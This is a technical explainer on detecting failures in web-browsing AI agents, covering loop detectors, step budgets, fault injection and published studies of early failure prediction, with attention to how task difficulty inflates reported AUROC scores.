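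A count of repeated actions can't by itself distinguish a sensible retry from a stuck agent, because repeating an action helps in some conditions and not in others. In the Failure condition, each action failed with probability 0.35, and trying again was the right response. People who did the same tasks needed 10.3 steps instead of 7.0, close to the 10.8 expected if they retried whatever failed. In the Remap conditions, single clicks no longer worked, so repeating them was useless.

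### A simple loop detector

The agents that Shahnovsky and Dror tested use a better rule, which halts a run when the agent repeats an action more than three times on the same observation. An action sometimes worked after one or two retries, which is a reason not to set the limit lower.

The following version looks at the whole run, not only at consecutive actions:

```
at the start of a run:
    seen = empty table of counts, all zero

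before each action:
    key = (action type, element, text typed,
           page fingerprint, scroll position)
    seen[key] = seen[key] + 1
    if seen[key] >= 4:
        flag the run as looping
```

Suppose the kettle agent clicks "Return item", reaches a help page, goes back, and keeps repeating this cycle. A count of consecutive identical actions stays at zero. The detector instead counts how many times the agent takes the same action on the same page, and flags the run on the fourth click of "Return item". It also compares scroll position, so that reading down a long page doesn't look like a loop. Deliberate waiting needs a separate, higher limit.

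The number of false alarms depends on how reliable the site is, so a detector that works well at one shop could be a nuisance at another. If actions fail independently with probability 0.35, the chance that an agent needs a fourth attempt at a given action is 0.35³, or 4.3%. A faultless agent that needs seven actions and retries each until it works would trigger the detector in about 26% of its runs (1 − (1 − 0.043)⁷). If only 5% of actions fail, that share of runs is below 0.1%.

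The detector misses loops in which the page changes every time, as when an agent keeps adding kettles to the cart. It also misses agents that wander. Shahnovsky and Dror compared a step-by-step agent with one that planned its whole route in advance. The planner took more steps on average (20 against 15) but repeated a slightly smaller share of its actions (19% against 21%). It often failed because its plan drifted from the right route.

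### Exhausted step budgets

Of the signals in the table, an exhausted budget has the clearest link to failure. In an appendix, Rosset and colleagues divided the expert-labelled AgentRewardBench runs according to whether the agent had exceeded its step budget:

| | Failed | Succeeded | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded the budget | 663 | 44 | 94% |
| Agent stopped by itself | 283 | 312 | 48% |

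Flagging every run that exhausts its budget would catch 70% of failures (663 of 946) and wrongly flag 12% of successes (44 of 356), so 94% of the flagged runs would be failures. For an agent that succeeds in 80% of its runs, the same detection and false-alarm rates would mean that about 59% of the flagged runs were failures.

The recall may not carry over to newer agents either. Rosset and colleagues also examined two later agents, built on Fara-7B and GPT-5, on three web benchmarks. Between 3% and 17% of the runs never terminated, but their verifier judged 29% to 84% to be failures. Even if every unterminated run failed, non-termination would have caught only 6% to 22% of the failures, depending on the agent and benchmark, because the agent stopped by itself in the rest.

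The signal also appears only after the agent has used all its steps, so it can't save any of them, but it can help an operator choose which finished runs to review. A comparison of two versions needs the same step limit for both, because raising the limit reduces the number of runs that reach it, whether or not the agent has improved.

### Run length

It seems natural to treat a long run as a warning, but a failing run can also be unusually short. Kara and colleagues measured this by injecting faults into the traffic of three agents, all built on GPT-4o, each on a different benchmark:

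| Benchmark | Fault | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | none | 12.4% | 12.6 |
| | network error | 3.7% | 3.2 |
| | server error | 5.3% | 3.0 |
| REAL | none | 17.0% | 18.6 |
| | network error | 4.5% | 6.3 |
| | server error | 7.1% | 12.8 |
| WebVoyager | none | 42.0% | 17.1 |
| | network error | 2.0% | 24.4 |
| | server error | 30.0% | 19.4 |

Network errors cut the WebArena runs to a quarter of their usual length because the agent quickly reported that the tasks were impossible. On WebVoyager, the same type of fault made runs longer. An alarm for long runs would have missed the WebArena failures. An operator should therefore watch for runs that are unusually short or long for that agent and type of task.

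Task difficulty is another complication, because hard tasks both take longer and fail more often. In this invented example, a long run is one of more than 20 steps:

| Tasks | Short runs that succeeded | Long runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 72 of 80 (90%) | 19 of 20 (95%) |
| Hard | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| All | 76 of 100 (76%) | 43 of 100 (43%) |

Long runs fail much more often than short ones overall. But among tasks of equal difficulty, they succeed slightly more often, perhaps because the agent gave up in many of the short runs. An operator who stopped runs for being long would mostly stop runs on hard tasks, including some that were about to succeed.

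Differences in task difficulty have also misled researchers studying coding agents. Thakur (2026), in *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal*, analysed 48,580 runs by 134 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. Three older models succeeded 12 to 13 percentage points more often in runs where they searched the code before their first edit. Among tasks of similar difficulty, the advantage shrank to 1 or 2 points, because the tasks on which the models searched first were mostly easier.

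### Errors and their direction

A tool error can come from the website, the agent or the software between them. In one run that Shahnovsky and Dror describe, the agent decided to scroll down but wrote the command in the wrong format, so the software did nothing. Their software ends a run after three invalid actions in a row. An operator should record an invalid command separately from a valid command that the site failed to carry out.

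Thakur found that the total number of errors in a coding run had almost no connection with failure, while the trend in errors was more informative. After controlling for run length, Cohen's *d* (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within them) was −0.14 for the number of errors and 0.43 for the trend. If the values in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these correspond to AUROCs of about 0.54 and 0.62, so even the trend is a weak signal.

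The trend appeared in 2,904 runs with one framework, SWE-Agent, but was inconsistent or close to zero in another, OpenHands. Thakur detected errors by searching for keywords, which misses some errors and flags others that did not occur. The error rates of successful and failed runs diverged only in the final third of the run, so this signal also arrives late.

This work does not test whether the trend matters for web agents, but an operator can easily check by comparing errors per step in the first, middle and last third of each finished run. If it does, two timeouts on the way to the order page in the kettle run would matter less than two after the agent clicks "Submit return".

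### How early failure becomes visible

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents to see how long mistakes take to show. Annotators marked the error that decided the outcome, the point after which the agent never recovered, and the first outward sign of trouble. The median steps for these were about 7, 12 and 16 respectively. In a typical failure, a monitor that relied on outward signs would therefore have detected trouble only after it was too late for the agent to recover.

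The annotators worked with hindsight and only on failed runs, and the timing could differ on websites. Still, the same problem is easy to imagine there. An agent that selects the toaster instead of the kettle at step 3 may complete the return without any errors or repeated clicks.

*Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more hopeful result for agents that answer questions by searching a collection of Wikipedia-like pages. It used a simple statistical model to predict failure from the first search alone, with inputs including the word overlap between the question, the query and the returned page, the length of the texts, and expressions of uncertainty. On runs not used to fit the model, the AUROC was 0.80 for one agent and 0.85 for another.

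However, the researchers had deliberately given the agents misleading pages in many of these runs. One type of misleading page reduced an agent's average answer score from 44.8 to 4.7 out of 100. Much of the predictor's success may therefore have come from detecting bad pages rather than struggling agents. Without the runs that used the most obviously wrong pages, the AUROCs were 0.75 and 0.76, but the remaining runs still included subtler misleading pages.

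An agent can recover from a bad first page. When only the early evidence was misleading and later searches worked normally, the score recovered to 39.1. A web operator could similarly check whether each page matches what the agent asked for and, if it doesn't, look at the page again before deciding that the run has failed.

### Agent faults and site faults

When an agent clicks "Return item" four times without effect, it may be aiming at the wrong spot, or the shop's button may be broken. CAPTCHAs, redesigns and outages can produce much the same log as an agent's mistakes:

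| Cause | What the log may contain | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| CAPTCHA or bot block | refusal codes, repeated clicks, an early stop | open the page in an ordinary browser |
| Redesign | missing elements, clicks without effect, back-navigation | see whether other runs began failing at the same page on the same day |
| Outage | timeouts, server errors, very short runs | request the page from another network |
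| Agent's mistake | repeated clicks, back-navigation, wrong items | have a person or another version try the same step |

Rosset and colleagues' process score makes allowances for bot blocks, login pages the agent has no password for, and products that are out of stock. An agent still loses points for ignoring an available filter or giving up after one failed attempt.

As the last item suggests, the site and the agent can both be at fault. When Kara and colleagues told their agents to refresh the page after a temporary error, the WebVoyager agent's success rate under network errors rose from 2% to 41%, almost the 42% it achieved without faults. The same instruction raised the rate only from 3.7% to 7.1% on WebArena and didn't help on REAL. An operator should therefore record separately whether the site failed and whether the agent responded sensibly.

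Grouping failures by site and by version can help locate the cause. If both versions start failing at one shop, the shop has probably changed. If only the new version fails at many shops, the agent is the more likely cause. The new version can also fill the log with access blocks that the old one would have avoided, for example by clicking so fast that shops take it for a hostile bot.

### Testing detectors with injected faults

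An operator can test its detectors as Wu tested automated checks, by causing faults on purpose. The proxy that Kara and colleagues built, WAREX, lets the tester choose both the type of fault and when it occurs, for instance on the first visit to a page, on every third visit, or at random. For the kettle agent, a set of tests might look like this:

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
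| None, but traffic still passes through the proxy | no alarm |
| Error page on the first visit to the order page | error logged, but no loop alarm if the agent refreshes and continues |
| Error page on every visit | site-fault alarm, and a loop alarm by the fourth identical attempt |
| Page's JavaScript delayed by 10 seconds | clicks without effect flagged, even though the page returned no error |

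The first test is a control, which matters because the proxy itself increased running time by about 10%. In the other tests, the operator knows when each fault occurred, so they can measure how often a detector missed faults and how many steps it took to react.

A run can succeed despite a fault. On WebVoyager, 30% of runs succeeded despite server errors, and delaying JavaScript did no harm, probably because live sites load so many scripts that blocking a few made little difference. The operator therefore has to verify each outcome, and should confirm that the fault changed the page before counting the lack of an alert as a missed detection.

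Agents also differ in how visibly they react to faults. With faults injected on REAL, a GPT-4o agent reloaded pages 46 times, while one built on GPT-OSS, a smaller model that received no screenshots, did so 15 times. A new version that reloads less often may be meeting fewer broken pages or failing to notice them.

These tests should use a test account or a copy of the site, because the shop still receives the agent's requests even when the proxy changes the pages that come back. A return submitted during a test on the live site would be real. Injected faults also can't be used to test for mistakes like choosing the toaster. For those, the operator needs past runs that people have checked, including successful ones, so that it can count false alarms as well as catches.

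## Can visible behaviour show early that a particular run will fail?

Repeated clicks, errors and exhausted step budgets are weak or late signs of failure when an operator looks at them one at a time. Several research groups have trained models to combine many such signs into one score, and often report AUROCs between 0.85 and 0.94. Most of the tests mix runs of many different tasks, so the scores may mainly reflect task difficulty, and a high AUROC may not mean that an operator could catch a failing kettle return after a few steps.

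### Predictors trained on logs

The figure of 0.94 comes from Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, who turn an agent's logs into a compact map of its habits. They replace each step with a short label, such as "search" or "edit", create one state for each label, and count how often each label follows each of the others. If *C*(*q*, *a*) is the number of times that action *a* followed state *q*, and there are *K* labels, the estimated probability of *a* is

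*P*(*a* | *q*) = (*C*(*q*, *a*) + 1) / (total count for *q* + *K*)

A run with many improbable transitions gets a high surprise score, and a classifier predicts failure from these scores and statistics for each state. The maps are small (7 to 43 states) and take less than a second to build. The datasets include WebArena, but the 0.94 comes from a set of telecom customer-service tasks, and the classifier used data from each complete run.

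*EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) aims to make benchmarking cheaper, since one pass through a benchmark can cost more than $2,000. After every step, the system computes several hundred features of the run so far, including counts of each type of action, the number of steps since the last error, and the words in the latest output. One classifier estimates the probability of success and another the probability of failure. When either probability passes a threshold, the system stops the run and records the predicted outcome. This saved 13% to 26% of steps on three benchmarks, and 89% to 97% of the predictions were right.

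None of the three benchmarks involved browsing. Shi and colleagues also held out agents rather than tasks, so the classifiers had already learned from other agents' attempts at the same tasks. That is reasonable for a benchmark with fixed tasks, but an operator's customers keep bringing new ones. Predicting success early also loses its purpose in live use. An evaluator can record a predicted success and stop the run, but a customer still needs the agent to finish the task.

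A third predictor, from *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to a web operator's problem. It is a small neural network trained on recorded WebArena runs. After each step, it uses the action, its arguments, the result and the status to update its estimate of the risk of failure. With a threshold chosen to allow about 10% false alarms, it flagged 65.7% of failed runs before they ended and 9.1% of successful ones. When it caught a failure, about 60% of the run remained on average.

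The average run had nine steps, so the typical alarm came around the fourth. Alarms that early would be useful if they depended on how the run was going, but the test can't show whether they did. Every task in the test set also appeared in the training set, so the network could have learned that runs containing certain search terms usually fail. The 6,047 runs also came from three agents, some recorded in 2023 and others built on GPT-5, and the network may have learned to recognise the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues say they have not measured performance on unseen tasks or agents.

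### Ranking runs without looking at them

Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, show with two programming tasks how much a predictor can gain from difficulty alone. The same agent attempted each task ten times. Suppose a predictor never looks at a run and simply gives it the failure rate of its task:

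| Task | Succeeded | Failed | Score for every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| django-10914 | 9 | 1 | 0.1 |
| django-10973 | 1 | 9 | 0.9 |

The 10 failed and 10 successful runs form 100 pairs. In the AUROC, a tie counts as half a point:

| Pair | Number of pairs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the hard task, success on the easy one | 81 | 81 |
| Failure on the easy task, success on the hard one | 1 | 0 |
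| Both runs from the same task | 18 | 9 |

The total is 90 points out of 100, so the AUROC is 0.90. Within each task the AUROC is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score. The predictor therefore can't help an operator decide which of ten attempts at django-10973 to stop.

In general, the pooled figure is a weighted average:

*A*<sub>pool</sub> = *w* · *A*<sub>within</sub> + (1 − *w*) · *A*<sub>cross</sub>

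Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same task and the same model, *A*<sub>within</sub> is the within-task AUROC, and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is the AUROC on all other pairs. In the example, *w* is 0.18, *A*<sub>within</sub> is 0.50 and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is 81/82, or 0.988. This gives 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90.

The weight *w* shrinks quickly as the number of tasks grows. In a set of 500 tasks with ten attempts each, about 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task. If a monitor for those runs improved from chance to perfect accuracy on same-task pairs and *A*<sub>cross</sub> stayed the same, its pooled AUROC would rise by about 0.0003.

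When *w* is small, the pooled figure can't show whether a predictor detects failing runs or relies on task difficulty, because either kind of predictor would do well on pairs from different tasks. To distinguish the two, researchers need to measure how well the predictor does without observing the run, and how well it does when comparing runs of the same task.

The distinction also matters when comparing versions of an agent. If a new version and the old one receive the same mix of requests, a monitor that measures only the difficulty of requests will give both the same average score, even if the new version fails twice as often.

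### Tests on repeated runs

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used four public collections in which the same model attempted the same task several times. Only model-task pairs with at least one success and one failure can contribute to within-task AUROC.

| Collection | Runs | Tasks | Models | Combinations with mixed outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 80,036 | 3,591 | 3 | 22% |
| SWE-rebench | 67,074 | 6,306 | 1 | 28% |
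| LiveClawBench | 6,834 | 134 | 17 | 22% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | 10,000 | 500 | 2 | 41% and 35% |

LiveClawBench covers assistant tasks in ten domains, and the other collections consist of programming tasks. The researchers trained predictors on the first few turns of each run, using features such as message lengths, error words, repetition and the variety of tools. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The next table compares these predictors with a score based only on how often the same model failed at the same task in its other attempts.

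| Collection | Past failures only, pooled | Predictor, pooled | Predictor, within task |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, after 5 turns | 0.945 | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| SWE-rebench, after 2 to 20 turns | 0.974 | 0.660–0.672 | 0.494–0.501 |
| LiveClawBench | 0.985 (median across models) | 0.732–0.752 | 0.498–0.542 |

Past failures did much better than the predictors in the pooled comparison, though they can't distinguish between runs of the same task. An operator has no past failures to consult for a new task, and predictions become much weaker. Predictions from the text of the programming problem and the name of the code repository scored only 0.598 and 0.616. But on LiveClawBench, predictions from the difficulty level and domain assigned by the benchmark's designers scored 0.826, better than those from watching the run.

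On LiveClawBench, past outcomes alone predicted failure with a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and adding features of the current run's visible behaviour raised this slightly, to 0.923. The increase required the complete run, so it doesn't show that failure can be predicted early.

The researchers also tested two of the published predictors. They rebuilt Cho and colleagues' predictor because the original code was unavailable, and their version gave nearly the same result on complete SWE-agent runs (0.806, against the published 0.799). After one turn, its AUROC was 0.565 pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

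EarlyEval could be tested with its released feature code. On SWE-rebench, its pooled AUROC was as high as 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so that score can only reflect the task. Among runs of the same task, its AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.52 over the first five steps. Even at the end of the run, the within-task AUROC stayed below 0.58, while the pooled figure reached 0.77. EarlyEval did slightly better on SWE-agent, scoring 0.50 to 0.57 after five steps.

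These results don't contradict the savings that Shi and colleagues reported. A system can make a benchmark much cheaper to run by recognising hopeless tasks, even though it can't tell which attempt at an ordinary task is going wrong.

Customer-service tasks show a similar pattern. On tau2-bench, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored each run by the outcomes of other attempts at the same task and got pooled AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.90, depending on the domain, model and agent configuration. Task difficulty could therefore account for much, but perhaps not all, of the 0.94 that Cho and colleagues reported on the same benchmark. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues didn't test on tau2-bench whether any monitor could distinguish failed from successful runs of the same task, so it is still unknown how much of the 0.94 reflects differences between runs rather than between tasks.

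### Checkpoints that reveal the future

Some tests of early prediction cut off each run at a fixed fraction of its final length, for example after 25% of its steps. This leaks the final length, which nobody knows while a run is in progress, because the predictor can calculate it from the number of steps it receives. With a 25% cutoff, five steps imply a 20-step run. The leak matters because run length is often related to failure.

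With the rebuilt predictor, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.630 at 25% of the way through each run. When they stopped every run after the same number of turns, chosen to give the predictor about as much to see, the AUROC fell to 0.566. Final length alone gave 0.614. An operator who tests a monitor on old logs should therefore stop every replay at the same step, say step 5, whether the run lasted 8 steps or 80.

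### Later turns and weaker models

On SWE-agent, within-task prediction improved as runs went on, with the AUROC rising from 0.517 after two turns to 0.599 after ten and 0.653 after twenty. Short runs drop out of the later comparisons, which could have caused a rise by itself. But among the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten turns, the AUROC still rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten. On SWE-rebench, which used a stronger model, the AUROC stayed at chance throughout the first twenty turns.

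This delay may explain why some systems do save money by stopping runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues point to FailFast–RestartSmart, a system for coding agents that raises no alarms during the first 20 steps and also uses progress on software tests as a signal. A web agent may have finished by then, since the WebArena runs that Huang and colleagues used lasted nine steps on average.

Failures also seem harder to predict in more capable models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the rank correlation between capability and predictability was −0.66. The within-task AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. These figures for single models are rough, because the collection has only 1,000 same-task pairs, or about 60 per model. The three Llama models on SWE-agent showed the same tendency: after ten turns, the AUROC was 0.636 for the smallest and 0.569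 for the largest.

The models differ in many ways besides capability, so the cause is uncertain. One plausible explanation is that when they fail, weak agents get stuck or produce errors, while strong agents competently do the wrong thing, like the agent that smoothly returns the toaster. If so, an operator using a current frontier model will get less early warning than most published figures suggest.

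### How accurate an early alarm would have to be

A weak signal could still be worth acting on if little is lost by stopping a run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this by replaying recorded runs under a fixed token budget. Each time, a policy chose an unsolved task and drew one of its recorded runs at random, and the tokens that run had used were deducted from the budget. The task counted as solved if the run had succeeded. A policy with a monitor could abandon the run after five turns, in which case only the tokens used up to then were deducted.

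Choosing tasks well helped much more than stopping runs. On one model's 500 tasks, a policy that favoured tasks likely to succeed with few tokens solved 162 within 2 million tokens, compared with 53 for a policy that tried every task in turn. It estimated the chances of success from another model's record on the same tasks. On a separate test with 250 tasks, policies that relied only on stopping runs solved 17 to 49 fewer tasks than the task-choosing policy, depending on the budget. Adding the monitor to the task-choosing policy reduced its total by 0.6 to 4.2 tasks, which was within the range of chance.

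The researchers then simulated monitors with known accuracy to find out how accurate a monitor would have to be for early stopping to help. Early stopping began to help at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. If the monitor made more of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. On SWE-rebench, even a perfect monitor brought no benefit at budgets of 2 to 10 million tokens. The early monitors they had measured had AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.55.

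These thresholds apply when the goal is to solve as many tasks as possible with a limited number of tokens. An operator can't skip a customer's kettle return just because refunds from that shop are difficult, though it could use an estimate of difficulty to pass the request to a stronger model or a person. The replay also measures only token use, not the harm from wrong actions. If a wrong click would return the customer's toaster instead, a much less accurate alarm might be worth having, as long as it makes the agent pause and ask rather than give up.

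### Signals from inside the model

If an agent's behaviour reveals little at first, its activations may reveal more. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Doomed from the Start* with three small open-weight models, of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, in two text environments. In TextCraft, a game, the agent makes items from recipes. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, it searches for a product, selects options and buys. The researchers collected 800 runs per model in each environment, with eight attempts at each TextCraft task and four at each WebShop task.

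After each round of interaction, they took the model's activations at the last token of its action. They fed these numbers to a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, which had learned to predict eventual failure from other tasks. A predictor of this kind is called a probe. The AUROC after one round varied widely:

| Environment | Model | After round 1 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextCraft | Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.86 | stays informative |
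| TextCraft | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 | stays informative |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.90 after round 3 |
| WebShop | Llama-3.2-3B | near chance | informative after round 2 |

The probes also reached about 0.8 early in ALFWorld, a simulation of household tasks. The claim that failure is predictable from the first round therefore holds much better in the crafting game than in the shop, the environment closest to a web agent's work.

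A predictor limited to behaviour was barely better than chance in the first round and became useful only around rounds 3 and 4, when over a third of the runs had already finished. Ruan and colleagues measured how many generated tokens each method saved by stopping runs, while requiring that 95% of the successful runs be allowed to finish. On WebShop with Qwen3-1.7B, the probe saved 41.6% of tokens and the behavioural predictor saved 9.9%. On TextCraft with Qwen-2.5-7B, they saved 42.2% and 24.8%, respectively. Adding behaviour to the probe brought no further gain.

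However, the behavioural predictor was a weak baseline. It used the number of tokens, the length of the run, a count of error messages and the average probability of the tokens in the agent's actions, which is an internal signal that many operators never see. It didn't use repeated clicks, unchanged pages or the text on the page, all of which an operator can record. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much worse a good external monitor would perform than a probe.

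Ruan and colleagues also did not fully control for task difficulty. They kept all runs of a task in the same data split, so a probe couldn't memorise which tasks usually failed, but it could still learn what hard tasks look like. For instance, a TextCraft recipe with many stages might produce recognisable activations in the first round of every attempt. They report neither a within-task AUROC nor a baseline that uses only the task description, although their repeated runs would have allowed both.

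The rise on WebShop, from 0.59 to 0.90 in two rounds, is more promising, because the customer's request was the same in round 3 as in round 1. Something that happened during the run must have improved the prediction. It may have been a mistake by the agent, or a search result showing that the product was hard to find, which would affect every attempt. The set of runs still in progress may also have changed.

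Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues looked for the same kind of signal in programming tasks while holding the task fixed. They replayed the recorded tokens through two open-weight models and trained linear probes on the activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns. The average within-task AUROC was 0.513 for one model and 0.509 for the other, where chance is 0.5. A probe could identify the code repository almost perfectly from the activations and estimate the length of the run. When runs from different tasks were pooled, three simple measures of length predicted failure better than the best probe, but they also stayed at chance within tasks.

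The researchers found no signal. To check that their method could have found one, they added a feature that encoded the outcome, and their probes detected it perfectly. With 142 usable tasks for the first model, they could rule out a within-task AUROC above roughly 0.55, but a weaker signal might exist. They tested only linear probes, and left out that model's longest runs because the activations took too much memory.

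The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because they made different comparisons. Ruan and colleagues found that activations predict failure across a mixture of tasks, while the later study found almost no early signal that distinguished failed from successful attempts at the same programming task. The models in the earlier study were also much smaller, which may have made their failures easier to predict. Repeating the same-task comparison on WebShop would show whether the task mix or model size explains the different results.

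### Searches that change direction

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, studied agents that answer difficult questions by searching the web and reading pages. They ran five open-weight models eight times on each of 646 questions from three benchmarks, with up to 80 tool calls per run. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, which an operator can request through any API. The researchers also calculated four measures from token probabilities, which are internal signals.

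Halfway through a run, none of the measures had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70. After the agent had finished, its stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.85. Using machine learning to combine the measures gave no better early prediction than stated confidence alone.

In the main experiment, the agent rated how useful its next step would be, not whether it would eventually find the answer, which could have explained the poor early results. The researchers therefore tried two other prompts that asked about eventual success, using one model on two of the benchmarks, and saw the same late rise. They set their checkpoints as fractions of the final length, which isn't known during a run, but any information this leaked would tend to make early prediction look better than it is.

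They attribute the late rise largely to path switching, in which an agent abandons one line of search for another. In one run, the agent had to identify a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters with a Nobel-winning student, and finally for both at once. Its stated confidence fell from 70% to 55% over these searches. In the next step, it opened the page about Francis L. Bartels, the correct answer. A monitor that stopped runs when confidence fell below 60% would have ended this one just before it succeeded.

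On BrowseComp, the English web-search benchmark, 87% of runs had at least one switch, and the average was 8.5 per run. To check whether hard questions alone could explain the pattern, Li and colleagues divided one model's BrowseComp runs into three groups by difficulty. In every group, the AUROC of stated confidence was between 0.49 and 0.57 just before the last switch and between 0.74 and 0.82 five steps after it. This only partly controls for difficulty, since questions within a group still differ. The analysis also relies on hindsight, because an operator watching a live run can't tell whether a switch will be the last.

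In a small additional experiment, a second language model read the run so far and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, it predicted failure somewhat better than the agent's own confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.68 compared with 0.56. By the end, the agent's confidence was the better predictor, at 0.93 compared with 0.81. The experiment covered only one agent on one benchmark. It also pooled the questions, so the second model's scores may partly reflect question difficulty, because hard questions produce more failed searches in every attempt.

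The three studies that compare internal with observable signals can be set side by side:

| Study | Tasks | Internal signals, early | Observable signals, early | Same task compared? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | crafting, simulated shop | near chance to 0.86 | barely above chance | no |
| Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues | programming | about 0.51 | near chance | yes |
| Li and colleagues | web research | below 0.60 | 0.60 for stated confidence, 0.68 for an observer | no, but grouped by difficulty in one test |

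Internal signals have a clear advantage only in the first row, and task difficulty may explain it. So it is not clear that an operator who uses a closed model is missing a reliable early warning.

### Waiting for the run to finish

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of acting on low confidence. AUQ pauses the agent mid-run and makes it reconsider its plan. BrowseConf-Neg lets the agent finish and, if its final confidence is below 90%, starts again with a warning that the previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave more correct answers with both models tested, on all three benchmarks.

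Across the models and benchmarks, 62% of runs failed. When runs were flagged halfway through for a stated confidence below 80%, 68% of the flagged runs went on to fail, which is hardly better than flagging runs at random. When the same threshold was applied at the end of a run, 95% of the flagged runs had failed, and the flags caught 46% of all failures.

Restarting these agents is safe because searching and reading change nothing. But if the kettle agent finishes with low confidence, it may already have submitted the return, and a second run could submit another. The operator would have to check the order page before restarting it.

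Failure may be easier to predict for agents that change things. On TerminalBench, where agents run commands that alter files, stated confidence had an AUROC between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues found fewer switches of direction there, and suggest that early mistakes persist and limit what the agent can do later. Shopping and account management fall somewhere in between, since the kettle agent can browse the list of orders freely but can't easily undo a submitted form. None of the experiments tested tasks like these on live sites.

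### The missing study of web agents

No published study appears to measure early failure prediction within tasks for agents that operate websites. Huang and colleagues used real browser runs but mixed tasks and agents. Ruan and colleagues used a simulated shop with small models, and Li and colleagues studied agents that only searched and read. It is therefore unclear whether the weak within-task results from programming also hold for web agents.

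Researchers could collect the necessary data without much difficulty. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) reports three independent attempts by one agent at each of WebArena's 812 tasks. The agent solved 65.4% of the tasks at least once and 43.3% every time, which leaves about 22%, or 180 tasks, with mixed outcomes. Each of those provides two pairs of a failed and a successful run. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give a formula for the spread of within-task AUROC that chance alone would produce, where *P* and *N* are the numbers of failed and successful runs of each task:

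√(Σ *P*·*N*·(*P* + *N* + 1) / 12) / Σ *P*·*N*

For 180 tasks with *P*·*N* = 2 and *P* + *N* = 3, this comes to √120 / 360, or about 0.03. A study of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a true within-task AUROC of about 0.585. That is enough to find a useful monitor, if one exists, but not to distinguish a very weak signal from none.

The result might well differ from programming, because websites themselves can make two runs of the same task end differently. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) lists timeouts, slow pages and occasional server errors, along with randomness in the model's output. A timeout appears in the log as soon as it happens, so failures that start with the website may be easier to spot early.

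Other causes of failure leave no such trace. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran the same desktop tasks repeatedly and found that reliability depends partly on how clearly the task is specified. If a customer has bought two kettles and asks to return "the kettle", one run may pick the right kettle and another the wrong one, and both logs will look equally orderly.

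An operator can test its own monitor by running the same version of the agent repeatedly on each of several test tasks that it sometimes fails, and checking every outcome. The operator then records the monitor's score at a fixed step, such as the fifth, and calculates the within-task AUROC. Real customers' requests seldom repeat exactly, but grouping them by shop and type of request gives a rough substitute for repeated runs. Requests within a group will still differ in difficulty, so the resulting AUROC may be too high.

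## When should an alarm stop a run?

A monitor can predict failure fairly well and still raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 runs, of which 100 would fail. The monitor catches 80% of the failures and flags 10% of the successes, which is somewhat better than PrefixGuard managed on WebArena:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would fail | 80 | 20 | 100 |
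| Would succeed | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms (47%) are correct. Stopping every flagged run would cut short 80 failures but also 90 successes, lowering the success rate from 90% to 81%. If the agent failed half as often, only 30% of the alarms would be correct.

### Weighing the two mistakes

Let *L* be the loss from stopping a run that would have succeeded, *S* the saving from stopping one that would have failed, and *p* the probability that the run will fail. The average gain from stopping is

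*p*·*S* − (1 − *p*)·*L*

This is positive when

*p* > *L* / (*L* + *S*)

Suppose the loss from stopping a run that would have succeeded is four times the gain from stopping one that would have failed (*L* = 4, *S* = 1). The operator should then stop a run only when its probability of failure exceeds 0.8. The flagged runs in the table fail 47% of the time, so stopping them all would gain 80 units and lose 360.

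*S* depends on what the agent is about to do. While the kettle agent is reading the list of orders, stopping a run that will fail saves only tokens and time. If the agent has selected the toaster and is about to click "Submit return", stopping it also prevents a wrong return. If avoiding the work of sorting out that return is worth 15 units, *S* rises from 1 to 16 and the threshold falls to 4/20, or 0.2. After the click, stopping can no longer prevent the return, so *S* drops and the threshold rises.

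The rule compares stopping now with letting the run finish. If the next step is harmless, it may be better to wait for more evidence.

### Calibrated probabilities

The rule needs calibrated probabilities, which means about 80% of the runs with a score of 0.8 should fail. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee this, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If a monitor halved all its scores, its AUROC would stay the same, but no run would reach 0.8.

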